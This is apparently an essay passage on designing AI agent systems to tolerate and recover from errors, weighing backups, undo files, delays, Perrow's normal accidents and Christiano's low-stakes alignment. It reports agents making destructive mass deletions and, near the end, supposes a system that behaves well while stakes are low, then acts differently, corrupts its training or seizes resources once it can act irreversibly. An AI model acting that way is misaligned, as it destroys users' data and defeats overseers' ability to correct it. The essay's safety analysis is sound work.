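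Suppose that for a firm, p is 2%, n and s are 90% each, L is £500,000, R is £20,000 and k is £1,000. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 480,000 − 1,000, or about £6,800 a year. If the agent can reach the backup and s falls to 10%, the backup loses the firm about £136 a year. A manager could rightly conclude that this backup is a waste of money, but it wouldn't follow that designing for error is.

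Storage is often the smallest burden of designing for error. Delays and approvals slow the work, and a gate that blocks irreversible actions also blocks useful ones, as POLAR did with legitimate returns and cancellations. Dung and Mai call the performance or money people give up for safety a "safety tax". The higher it is, the more tempted developers will be to skip safety measures. Their extreme example is a proposal to build only AI systems as capable as those of 2010, which would be safe, but many developers would ignore it.

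A delay slows work least when it applies only to the final step. Abdelwahab recommends that designers "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". When a customer deletes a volume, Railway stores the data for two more days, but the customer can carry on working at once. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, quoted by IT Brew, suggests leaving critical changes to an ordinary script that also writes an "undo file" with the original state. Undo can even make up for the time it takes, since STRATUS solved three times as many problems when it could undo its failed attempts.

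The formula leaves out who bears the loss. When PocketOS went down, car-rental firms lost access to their bookings, and the false tip could have done far more harm to the police and a grieving family than to Anthropic. A firm that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on repair.

### Whether a safety net makes people careless

People with a safety net may take more risks, like Hansson's drivers with better brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes and found that those with them had no fewer accidents. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned of "social shirking", in which people check less carefully because they know that others are checking too. Software can show a similar pattern without any psychology. The learner with a perfect undo in the taxi problem apparently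 kept attempting illegal actions because training did little to discourage them.

How much this matters depends on how much the error rate rises. Without a backup, the invented firm expects to lose 2% of £500,000, or £10,000 a year. With one, it pays £1,000 plus an average of £111,200 for each serious error, since about a fifth of errors still go unrepaired. The two costs are equal when p reaches about 8%, so staff and agents would have to become four times as error-prone before the backup cost more than it saved.

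Some of the extra errors may be worth accepting when each takes only a few seconds to undo. Shneiderman and colleagues recommend making actions reversible partly because it encourages people to try unfamiliar options, and people who experiment more will also make more mistakes.

The calculation changes if the carelessness spreads to actions that can't be undone. A person who approves 200 harmless edits without reading them may approve a payment the same way, and the backup can't recover the money. Inconsistent safeguards make this more likely. Until April 2026, Railway users could restore a volume for 48 hours if they deleted it through the website, but not if software requested the deletion. Someone used to the website could have wrongly assumed that both kinds of deletion were reversible. Designers can reduce the danger by making irreversible actions look different from reversible ones.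 They can also count the errors that people undo, so that they notice a rising error rate while the errors are still harmless.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

In October 1966, part of the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The metal came from a plate that the builders had added as a safety measure. The sociologist Charles Perrow discussed the case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), where he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Such systems are interactively complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next, with little slack in between. Adding a safeguard can make matters worse, because it is one more part that can interact with the others.

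There are examples in software too. The GitLab engineer deleted the main database while trying to repair its duplicate, which was itself a safeguard. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed runs by a team of agents. In 26 of them, a content filter meant to block harmful text had crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. People who had labelled the runs usually blamed a different agent. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often the filter does harm.

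Perrow's argument is stronger against some safeguards than others. An automatic repair agent adds complexity because it changes the same system as the agent it is correcting. A backup on a disconnected disk hardly interacts with anything, and a 48-hour delay loosens coupling by giving people time to think. Designers who take the argument seriously should therefore prefer safeguards that add slack over those that add automatic reactions.

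Researchers at Berkeley reached a more optimistic answer by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where aircraft land within a minute or so of each other on a crowded deck. Even the lowest-ranking sailor who sees a danger can halt operations without asking a superior, and isn't punished for being wrong. The crew trains constantly and has overlapping duties, so several people watch each landing. On this view, complexity is manageable if people look for small failures and report them.

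The debate is not settled. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found a series of near-accidents, including in organisations with excellent safety records, that fitted Perrow's account better. The carrier is an encouraging example, but few firms can copy it. Its crew rehearses the same operation every day, whereas an office worker may supervise an agent between other tasks, and the model behind the agent may change within months. The easiest part to copy is the rule that anyone may stop the operation without justifying it first.

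### Low-stakes alignment

The clearest case for tolerating error in AI is *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It calls a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much. People then care only about an AI system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, they can retrain it before its errors add up to serious harm.

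Suppose an agent answers 10,000 customer emails a day, and a new kind of question leads it to get 1% of them wrong, at a cost of £5 each. If engineers need five days to notice the problem, label better answers and retrain the model, the fault costs

10,000 × 0.01 × £5 × 5 = £2,500

The firm can accept that and doesn't need a model that handles every new question correctly the first time. Christiano wanted to divide the alignment problem in two. In a low-stakes setting, researchers can concentrate on giving the system a training signal that rewards what people want, and leave rare disasters to separate work. The low-stakes assumption guarantees that repair will be possible in time, whereas the PocketOS founder could only hope for that.

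One bad enough decision violates the condition. If the email agent sends a stranger the entire customer database, retraining will make a repeat less likely but won't bring the data back. The theorems on irreparable error address this problem.

It can also fail when many small decisions come faster than anyone can retrain the model. Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Each file may have mattered little on its own, but the deletion ended long before anyone could have collected a training example. Copies of one model also share its faults. If a million copies make the same £10 mistake in the same hour, the total cost is £10 million, though each user sees a minor mistake.

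Training corrects only the mistakes that the people or programs judging the output recognise. If customers give high ratings to answers that are pleasant but wrong, each further round of training will produce more of them. These errors accumulate even when the stakes of each answer are low.

The hardest failure to rule out is a system that behaves well while its decisions are unimportant, then behaves differently once it can do something irreversible. Its average record would be poor evidence of how it will act at that point. Christiano's condition requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. Whether that holds depends partly on how capable the systems are and partly on what access people give them. An email agent that can't open the customer database can't send it to anyone, so its owner can risk letting it learn from its mistakes.
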